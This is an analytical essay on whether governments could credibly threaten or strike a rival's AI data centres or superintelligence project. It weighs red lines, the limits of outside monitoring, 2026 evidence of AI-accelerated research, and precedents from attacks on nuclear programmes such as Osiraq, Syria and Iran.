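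An earlier line could forbid models with certain dangerous abilities. But Abecassis points out that a model built to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, even if no one intended it. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after its main training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

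Abecassis would draw the line earlier still, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. A line there would be much easier to monitor, but it would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

It would also require a different sort of threat, because both countries already have large data centres. Schelling distinguished deterrence, which keeps an opponent from starting something, from what he called compellence, which makes him do something. A demand to dismantle existing data centres would be an attempt at compellence. A country trying to deter can wait indefinitely for its opponent to move, but a country trying to compel has to set a deadline, and often has to start applying pressure before anyone believes the threat.

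Gradual pressure can sometimes achieve what an ultimatum would. In June 1945 French troops under de Gaulle refused to leave a corner of northern Italy that France hoped to annex. Truman stopped sending supplies to the French army rather than attacking it. The army depended completely on those supplies, and the French withdrew. Cutting off a rival's chips is similar, and no single day of the cutoff gives the rival an obvious reason to go to war. But a cutoff works slowly, and a rival that can make its own chips may outlast it.

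### What outsiders can see

Satellites can photograph a large data centre, and customs records may reveal shipments of chips. In an essay for AI Frontiers, Arnold contrasts these with three things that are mostly hidden: new algorithms, new model designs, and better ways of learning from data. A laboratory can make great progress in all three without building any new facilities.

His main example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek spent much less on it than American companies spent on their best models, used much less infrastructure, and credited the savings partly to better algorithms. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

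American models can also take less computation to train than they appear to. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. Some of these models were among the most advanced available. A rival watching for training runs above that level would have missed them.

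Arnold worries that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was close to superintelligence, or might miss a new design until it was too late. A government that was afraid enough of noticing too late might attack on weak evidence, and its rival, knowing this, might attack first. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also doubts the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival reaches superintelligence.

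Spies can find out some of what satellites cannot. Arnold thinks spying is easier for China, because American laboratories have been lax about security while leading Chinese companies have close ties to a secretive state. China might therefore base its threats on better information than the United States could. But the spying would itself cause alarm, because an agent who copied an algorithm to judge the danger would also be stealing it.

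### How much warning there would be

Evidence from 2026 suggests that outsiders could receive ample general warning and still miss the moment that mattered. One measure of progress is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text before later training turns it into a useful assistant. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's figures going back to GPT-3.5 (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

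The public therefore saw these figures nine months after the change began, and only because OpenAI chose to publish them. Foreign intelligence services may have known sooner, and there were public clues. In the anonymous commentary *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, OpenAI had solved some old problems and was catching up, so the jump need not mean that AI was rapidly improving itself. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Even a government with the exact numbers would have to decide which explanation was right.

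METR also examined AI-driven research inside Anthropic, with far more access than a foreign government could expect. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret much of it. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests a more ordinary explanation, that Anthropic was late to benefit from a training method that had sped up OpenAI's progress in 2024.

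Anthropic's own safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with the speedup plausibly due to AI. The company told investors in the autumn that it might imminently reach this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic had already reached it. Even though Anthropic wrote the definition and has all the data, informed people could still disagree about whether it had reached the threshold.

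Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that a capabilities explosion will follow. If Cotra's extrapolation were right and a government learned of the acceleration nine months late, it would have three months to convince its leaders, issue a warning, try sabotage, find out whether it had worked, and decide whether to bomb. Better intelligence-gathering would give the government more time, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

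### A line short of the danger

Supporters of red lines can reply that a line doesn't have to mark exactly where a project becomes dangerous, as long as both sides recognise it. Schelling thought it implausible that Americans who had given up California would make a stand at the Mississippi, but slightly more plausible there than at any other line nearby, because everyone can see a river. Two governments might likewise agree on a maximum size for data centres, even if nothing special happened at that size.

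Such a line could solve the problem in the five-step example, where the government hesitated at the first step because it saw only an even chance that the project would continue. If the rival then crossed a well-known line despite a warning, the government might conclude that the rival meant to complete all five steps. The government's estimate of the danger would rise from 12 to 20 per cent while a strike could still remove most of that danger.

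The inference fails if harmless projects cross the line too. Suppose one large AI project in ten is a bid for superintelligence, and every bid crosses the line. If a tenth of the harmless projects also cross it, a project that crosses has about a 53 per cent chance of being a bid. If nine-tenths of them do, the chance is about 11 per cent, barely higher than the 10 per cent chance for any large project.

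Ordinary commercial work would probably cross most of the lines that writers have proposed. A company might build a huge data centre to serve chatbots and edit videos. Companies also have good reason to automate their own research, and if Cotra is right, Anthropic passed its threshold while developing products for sale. Arnold notes that the major American laboratories openly say they are trying to build AGI or superintelligence. Their commercial work and the bid may therefore be the same thing, and a government that believed them should already be alarmed.

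Pachocki proposed that companies commit to common limits based on loss and other measurements until they can better understand and monitor their models. He meant voluntary restraint, not military threats, but the replies show how hard it is to choose a good limit even with access to the data. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored only 137, according to Faisal, so a limit on loss could have stopped it while allowing the more capable o3.

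A company could also cheat by making a capable model score badly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a very capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinitely bad perplexity. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. They also warn that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit held, so a company that broke it could catch up very quickly. They still favour the proposal, preferably combined with limits on algorithmic progress.

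According to Faisal, Kaplan wants independent auditors inside the laboratories. If a rival government trusted those auditors, expelling them would be a much better red line than the size of a building, because it would be sudden, visible and unnecessary for ordinary business. Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because the threat depends on a line that the threatening state cannot monitor without inspections. The two governments would probably have to agree on inspections before the threat could work.

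An early line also weakens the threat because a government that bombed a half-built data centre would be risking war over a site that, by itself, endangered nobody's survival. It would be acting to uphold a rule, much as Washington would have been at Quemoy, and the target would have similar reasons to doubt that it would act. That doubt would be weakest if the government were known to believe that the later steps were almost certain to follow, since it would then see its survival at stake from the first step. Yudkowsky's proposed ban relies on such a belief.

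## What governments did when they called a rival's weapons a threat to survival

The nearest precedent for attacking a rival's AI project is attacking its nuclear programme. Both grow in stages on the rival's own territory, and an attack can delay either one before it harms anyone. Leaders have often said that their country's survival depended on stopping a rival's nuclear programme, but only some used force.

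### What made an attack more likely

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could identify from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. Three conditions made this more likely: the two states had already fought each other, the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and the two had very different foreign policy interests. Other researchers have since rerun the analysis and reproduced the result for past conflict.

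Governments rarely attacked a rival's nuclear facilities. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that a state targeted the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Most happened in wars that had started for other reasons. The Allies attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi plants in 1991. The political science blog Good Authority counts only two peacetime strikes before 2025, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria.

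Fuhrmann also describes at least seven rivalries in which a government seriously considered an attack but held back. Indira Gandhi, for example, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s, Moscow asked Washington to help it attack a South African plant and got no encouragement.

The best statistical support for the survival argument comes from an earlier version of the study, in which Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) found no sign that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation deterred states from attacking nuclear programmes. States would accept serious consequences if they thought a particular country's bomb seriously threatened them. But the targets in these data had no nuclear weapons, so the attackers risked only conventional retaliation. The finding also covers governments that only considered an attack.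 Fear may lead a government to consider an attack, while the expected consequences decide whether it goes ahead. Fuhrmann thinks such consequences helped keep the United States from bombing China and North Korea.

### Governments that attacked

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that if Israel had stood by, Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and "another Holocaust would have happened in the history of the Jewish people". Iraq could do little to retaliate because it had no nuclear weapons and was already at war with Iran.

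The raid may have increased the danger. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, Iraq meant to use the reactor to gain expertise, not to produce plutonium for weapons. The attack provoked a far more determined effort to build a bomb, and Iraq was close to succeeding when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted it. In the model of striking and waiting, e is the share of the danger that a strike removes, and it would have been negative over those ten years.

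Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in September 2007 is a better test of whether stakes matter, because two governments considered bombing the same building. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the US air force could easily destroy the reactor, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning "would create severe blowback". Israel then carried out the attack itself. The United States had the stronger air force and less to fear from Syrian retaliation, so the most likely explanation is that Israel had more at stake. Syria bulldozed the ruins and did not retaliate, and few governments complained.

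The strikes on Iran were much larger. In June 2025 Israel, joined by the United States, attacked Iranian nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign that destroyed or badly damaged most of the country's enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran fired missiles at Israel and an American base in Qatar in response. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked again. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu spoke of an "existential threat". President Trump cited "imminent threats", but *Questions cloud Trump's case for war against Iran* (Dunlop, 2026) notes doubts about his claim that Iranian missiles could soon reach the United States.

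Israelis had long disagreed about whether even a nuclear-armed Iran would threaten their country's existence. Years earlier, two successive heads of Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, had suggested that it would not. A government can therefore cite survival as its reason for attacking even when some of its best-informed officials doubt that survival is at stake.

The second attack on Iran shows that a threat can fail even when the target has good reason to believe it. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran only eight months earlier, so Iranian leaders could hardly have doubted that they were able to do it again. *What Is 'Operation Epic Fury'* (Ward, 2026) reports that the two governments had repeatedly warned they would strike again if Iran pressed ahead with its nuclear and missile programmes. The warnings did not produce a settlement that satisfied Washington. Iranian leaders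 may have hoped the threat was a bluff, or may have thought giving in would be worse than another attack.

Partial restraint did not save Iran either. In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said his agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair the damaged sites, according to PTI's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). But Iran had kept inspectors away from the sites and its enriched uranium, so its enemies could not be sure it had stopped. This made any promise not to attack it hard to keep.

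The attackers' aims had also grown. In June 2025 the United States limited its strikes to three nuclear facilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'massive and ongoing operation' against Iran*. In February 2026 it aimed to "dismantle the Iranian regime's security apparatus", according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Launch Operation Epic Fury* (2026), and Trump urged Iranians to overthrow their rulers. If Chinese leaders were told that an American strike would hit only one data centre, they might remember how soon a limited attack on Iran led to a war against its government. That would make the strike more frightening, but also make China more likely to treat it as the start of a general war.

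Nobody outside Iran knows how much of its nuclear programme survives. The IAEA says Iran has 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent needed for weapons, but it has been unable to verify what has happened to this stockpile since the first attack. ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites experts who think the stockpile could be enough for up to ten bombs. As of mid-November 2026 Iran had also refused to let inspectors into an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had declared the year before. The bombing destroyed machinery but also led Iran to shut out the inspectors who could have judged the remaining danger. A government that bombed a data centre might likewise lose its best sources of information and not know whether copies of the AI had survived.

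### Governments that held back

NSC-68, the National Security Council's April 1950 study of the Soviet threat, warned of the possible destruction "not only of this Republic but of civilization itself". The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb eight months earlier, and NSC-68 projected that it would have about 200 by 1954, enough to seriously damage the United States. In 1950 the United States had around 300 bombs and the Soviet Union only a handful, so a government that feared for its survival had a strong reason to attack before it lost that advantage.

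Some American officials raised the idea of attacking the Soviet Union first. In September 1950 the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. In a 1953 memorandum to Dulles, Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best available moment.

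NSC-68 nevertheless rejected preventive war. It argued that atomic bombing alone was unlikely to make Moscow surrender, that Soviet armies would probably be able to overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant. By early 1955 official policy had ruled out preventive war. The Soviet programme continued undisturbed, and within a few years Soviet bombers could reach American cities.

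According to one adviser, President Kennedy thought in the early 1960s that a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified documents to trace what the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered doing about China's nuclear program. Kennedy mused about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities. His officials studied bombing, sabotage and a commando raid by Chinese Nationalists from Taiwan, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested looking into a nuclear attack. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would take action against China or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested.

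Kennedy had reached his view before anyone in his government had carefully studied what a Chinese bomb would change. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, studied the question in 1963 and concluded that a bomb would not alter the balance of power in Asia. China would remain within range of American weapons while the United States was mostly out of range of China's, so Beijing would probably be cautious. In a second study in April 1964, Johnson estimated that an attack would delay China's program by only four or five years. American intelligence might have missed some nuclear sites, and China would probably rebuild underground. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia.

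On 15 September 1964 President Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let China test its bomb rather than make an unprovoked attack. They left open the options of acting jointly with Moscow and of striking if war broke out for some other reason. The Soviet ambassador then declined to discuss a joint approach, and China tested its bomb on 16 October. Burr and Richelson think the American election, only weeks away, probably also encouraged restraint. They judge that an attack would have done far more harm than good, and that Robert Johnson's forecast of Chinese caution proved far more accurate than Kennedy's fears.

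An attack might also have hit the wrong site. The CIA believed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and that a suspected reactor at Baotou could not produce enough before 1965. The bomb instead used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson had said might be impossible to complete. A sabotage team that destroyed Baotou would have left the Lanzhou plant intact.

American officials also found that threatening an attack could undermine preparations for one. In September 1964 William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, suggested hinting at preventive action in a speech. Robert Johnson objected that a warning could help China foil the attack and give Beijing a justification for its bomb. A government planning a surprise strike on an AI project has the same reason to keep quiet, but it cannot deter the project with a threat it never communicates.

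By 1969 China had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union was considering attacking it. On 2 March Chinese troops killed a group of Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island. Gerson (2010) writes in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* that Mao wanted to deter Soviet aggression by showing that China would not be bullied, but that Moscow saw the ambush as proof of an increasingly hostile regime. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive describe Soviet leaders as worried about China's nuclear potential. Over the following months Moscow hinted several times that it might use nuclear weapons, particularly against Chinese nuclear facilities.

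China dismissed the first hints of a Soviet strike but took them seriously after 27 August, when the CIA director told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to one. Gerson suggests that Chinese leaders thought Moscow would not ask other governments unless it might really attack. This is an inference from incomplete archives, but the timing fits. An American warning about a Chinese AI project might likewise be more convincing if Beijing learned that Washington had privately asked Japan and Britain how they would respond to a strike.

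Gerson counts the crisis as a rare success for nuclear threats, because China agreed to negotiate about the border. But Moscow was asking for talks, a small concession compared with giving up the bomb. China kept its weapons and went on building more. Its leaders became far more frightened than Moscow probably intended. They feared the talks were cover for a surprise attack, fled Beijing in October, and put their nuclear forces on full alert.

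### Whether nuclear weapons made the difference

If governments attack only states that cannot reply with nuclear weapons, fear for survival should be a poor predictor of what the United States or China would do about the other's AI. All but two of the main cases fit this pattern. North Korea is included as a case because William Perry, the American defence secretary in 1994, later said that Washington had been prepared to risk a war to stop the country's nuclear programme.

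| Target | Nuclear weapons at the time | Other retaliation the attacker had to fear | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1949–54 | Few, then hundreds | Invasion of Western Europe | No attack |
| China, 1963–64 | None | Attacks on Taiwan or American bases | No attack |
| China, 1969 | A small, crude arsenal | A long land war | Threats, then talks |
| Iraq, 1981 | None | Little, since Iraq was fighting Iran | Attack |
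| North Korea, 1994 | None confirmed | Attack on South Korea | Diplomatic bargain |
| Syria, 2007 | None | Missiles against Israel | Attack |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | None | Missiles against Israel, American bases and Gulf states | Attack |

In every case where a government attacked, the target had no nuclear weapons. But China in 1964 and North Korea in 1994 had no proven nuclear weapons either, and neither was attacked. The prospect of conventional retaliation can therefore be enough to discourage a much stronger state, though it is not always enough, since Israel and the United States attacked Iran despite its missiles.

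Nuclear weapons do not completely protect a state's nuclear facilities from attack. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's nuclear centre at Dimona in 1991, although Israel was widely believed to have the bomb. The missiles missed, and the two countries were already on opposite sides of a war. Fuhrmann gives no example of a peacetime attack that damaged a nuclear state's nuclear facilities. Because there are so few cases, and most nuclear states are also large or have powerful friends, nobody can separate the effect of nuclear weapons from that of size and conventional strength.

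The other predictors apply unevenly to the United States and China. The two countries fought in Korea, and their foreign policies differ widely. But autocracies were more likely targets than democracies, and when Fuhrmann wrote, every state without nuclear weapons that had suffered such an attack was undemocratic. An American attack on a Chinese AI project is therefore somewhat easier to imagine than the reverse. Writers on MAIM often worry more about a Chinese attack on an American project, but there is no close precedent for a state in China's position attacking the territory of a democratic, better-armed nuclear power in peacetime.

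Supporters of the survival argument can object that a nuclear programme never threatened as much as superintelligence might. Washington could live with a Chinese bomb because it could deter China from using it, which might not be possible with a superintelligence. This is a good reason not to treat the nuclear record as a forecast, but it also makes the argument depend on a claim about AI that the nuclear cases cannot support. Kennedy also believed that the threat he faced, a Chinese bomb, was intolerable, but Johnson's government examined the danger more closely and concluded that it was tolerable.

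The lower steps of MAIM's escalation ladder have better precedents. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Natanz without starting a war. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but governments would probably be tempted to use a similar cyberweapon even against a nuclear-armed state, because it kills nobody and the attacker can deny responsibility.

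### When the target can hide its programme

In most of these cases, governments were unsure what the other side was building. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, use a game-theoretic model to show why this uncertainty matters. They point out that most large, sudden shifts in power result from a decision to invest in weapons, and that threats can influence that decision. Many theories of preventive war instead treat a rival's rise as something that happens without such a decision, as with rapid economic growth.

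In Debs and Monteiro's model, perfectly visible investment leads to peace, because the potential builder knows that its rival would see the programme and attack, so it does not start. If the builder might go undetected, it may be tempted to finish a bomb in secret. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the Bush administration justified partly by the danger of an Iraqi bomb. Inspectors later found no active nuclear weapons programme.

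The model also implies that the more effective a preventive war would be, the more likely it is to hit a state that was not building weapons. In the model of striking and waiting, the effective limited strike was worthwhile once the danger exceeded about 13 per cent. If a secret bid for superintelligence would certainly ruin the threatener, a harmless project would do nothing, and outsiders could not tell them apart, rivals would make secret bids no more than about 13 per cent of the time, because a higher rate would bring a certain attack. But at that rate, about 87 per cent of attacks would hit harmless projects. If the strike were so weak that it was worthwhile only above 80 per cent, about 20 per cent of attacks would hit harmless projects.

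AI combines both situations. A very large data centre is easy to see, so a threat could discourage a government from building one, but algorithms are easy to hide, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. If better algorithms allowed a company to reach superintelligence with fewer chips, rivals could no longer rely on seeing the project in time and would have more reason to attack on suspicion. Even if they can see a data centre, they may not be able to tell whether it is being used to develop superintelligence, since ordinary commercial ones look much the same.

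### Russia's warnings over Ukraine

Russia said its survival was at stake in Ukraine, and others did not quite believe it. When President Putin ordered the invasion in February 2022, he called it a matter of "life and death" for Russia and warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen before. Three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on heightened alert. In September 2022 he said he would use all available means to protect Russian territory and that this was not a bluff.

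Western governments tested these warnings gradually, sending artillery, then long-range rockets, tanks and fighter aircraft, and watching how Moscow reacted after each step. Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. That November the United States let Ukraine fire American missiles into Russia, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged strategic bombers at Russian air bases. Russia replied with conventional attacks, including one with a new type of missile, but did not use nuclear weapons.

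The warnings still had some effect. President Biden refused to send American troops or enforce a no-fly zone, and said that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would mean a third world war. His government also hesitated for months over several weapons it eventually sent. In autumn 2022, as the Russian army retreated, American officials took the possibility of a Russian nuclear strike very seriously.

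Western leaders seem to have judged Russia's stakes for themselves instead of accepting Putin's description. They did not think Russia would cease to exist if it lost Donetsk, but they could see that a war with NATO might threaten its survival. That fits Press's finding that leaders look at power and interests in the current crisis. This pattern is less helpful to a state that fears a rival's AI, because the rival would judge that state's stakes for itself too, and the state could not point to anything as familiar as an army on its border.

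The parallel is limited because Russia was threatening nuclear retaliation, as Dulles had, while a government that feared an AI project could make the more believable threat of a conventional strike on the project itself. The attack on the Russian bombers suggests that a nuclear state may suffer serious damage to valuable military assets on its own soil without using nuclear weapons. But Ukraine was defending itself in a war that Russia had started, and Russia might have reacted quite differently to an American strike on the same bases in peacetime.

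### Threats that leave few traces

Any list of famous crises leaves out the threats that worked best. If a government quietly gives up the idea of building a bomb because it expects an attack, there may be no crisis for historians to study. In Debs and Monteiro's model, this happens when a programme would be easy to see. Suppose ten governments think about building a bomb, seven drop the idea for fear of attack, and three go ahead. Historians who found only those three would conclude that threats always fail, although they had worked in seven cases out of ten.

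Secrecy also distorts the record, because plans for attacks that never happened can stay hidden for decades. Officials kept one adviser's account of Kennedy's remarks about China classified until 1994, and Robert Johnson's 1964 study was still classified when Burr and Richelson wrote about it. Restraint may therefore be more common than the known cases suggest. Soviet and Chinese archives are harder to use than American ones, so the record probably also misses plans made in Moscow and Beijing.

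Neither gap can prove that threats work, since a government may abandon nuclear weapons because of their cost, an ally's promise or a change of leader. Hidden successes are also more plausible against countries that never began a nuclear weapons programme than against established nuclear powers. No nuclear power has given up its arsenal because another state threatened to attack it. South Africa dismantled its bombs as the Cold War and apartheid were ending. Hidden successes might therefore be a reason to expect threats to keep smaller countries from trying to build superintelligence, but they are weak evidence of whether threats would stop the United States or China, which already have the companies, chips and data centres.

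### The data centres hit in the Gulf

Commercial data centres have already been attacked in war. In early March 2026, days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Amazon reported that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby drone strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks interrupted cloud services in the region, and Amazon advised customers to move their work elsewhere.

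These attacks show that a data centre is a fairly easy target. It is large and cannot move, and damage to its power or cooling can stop the computers even if the building survives. A state much weaker than the United States used cheap weapons to disrupt the property of one of America's largest companies. This supports the claim by Hendrycks and his co-authors that AI projects are easy to sabotage, at least where owners have not prepared for war.

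Iran's strikes on American cloud sites do not show that a state would start a war to stop an AI project. Iran was already under attack by the United States, so it had much less to lose by striking than a country at peace would. The sites provided ordinary cloud services, and nobody has produced evidence that Iran believed it was interrupting a bid for superintelligence. Customers who could move their work to another region also lost less than a laboratory would if it lost the only site large enough for a training run.

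The attacks also do not show how a nuclear power would respond to a strike on its own territory. The data centres were American-owned, but they were in countries without nuclear weapons, and the United States was already bombing the country it would have wanted to punish. If a missile hit a laboratory in Texas or Inner Mongolia during peacetime, the American or Chinese government would have to decide whether a war had begun.
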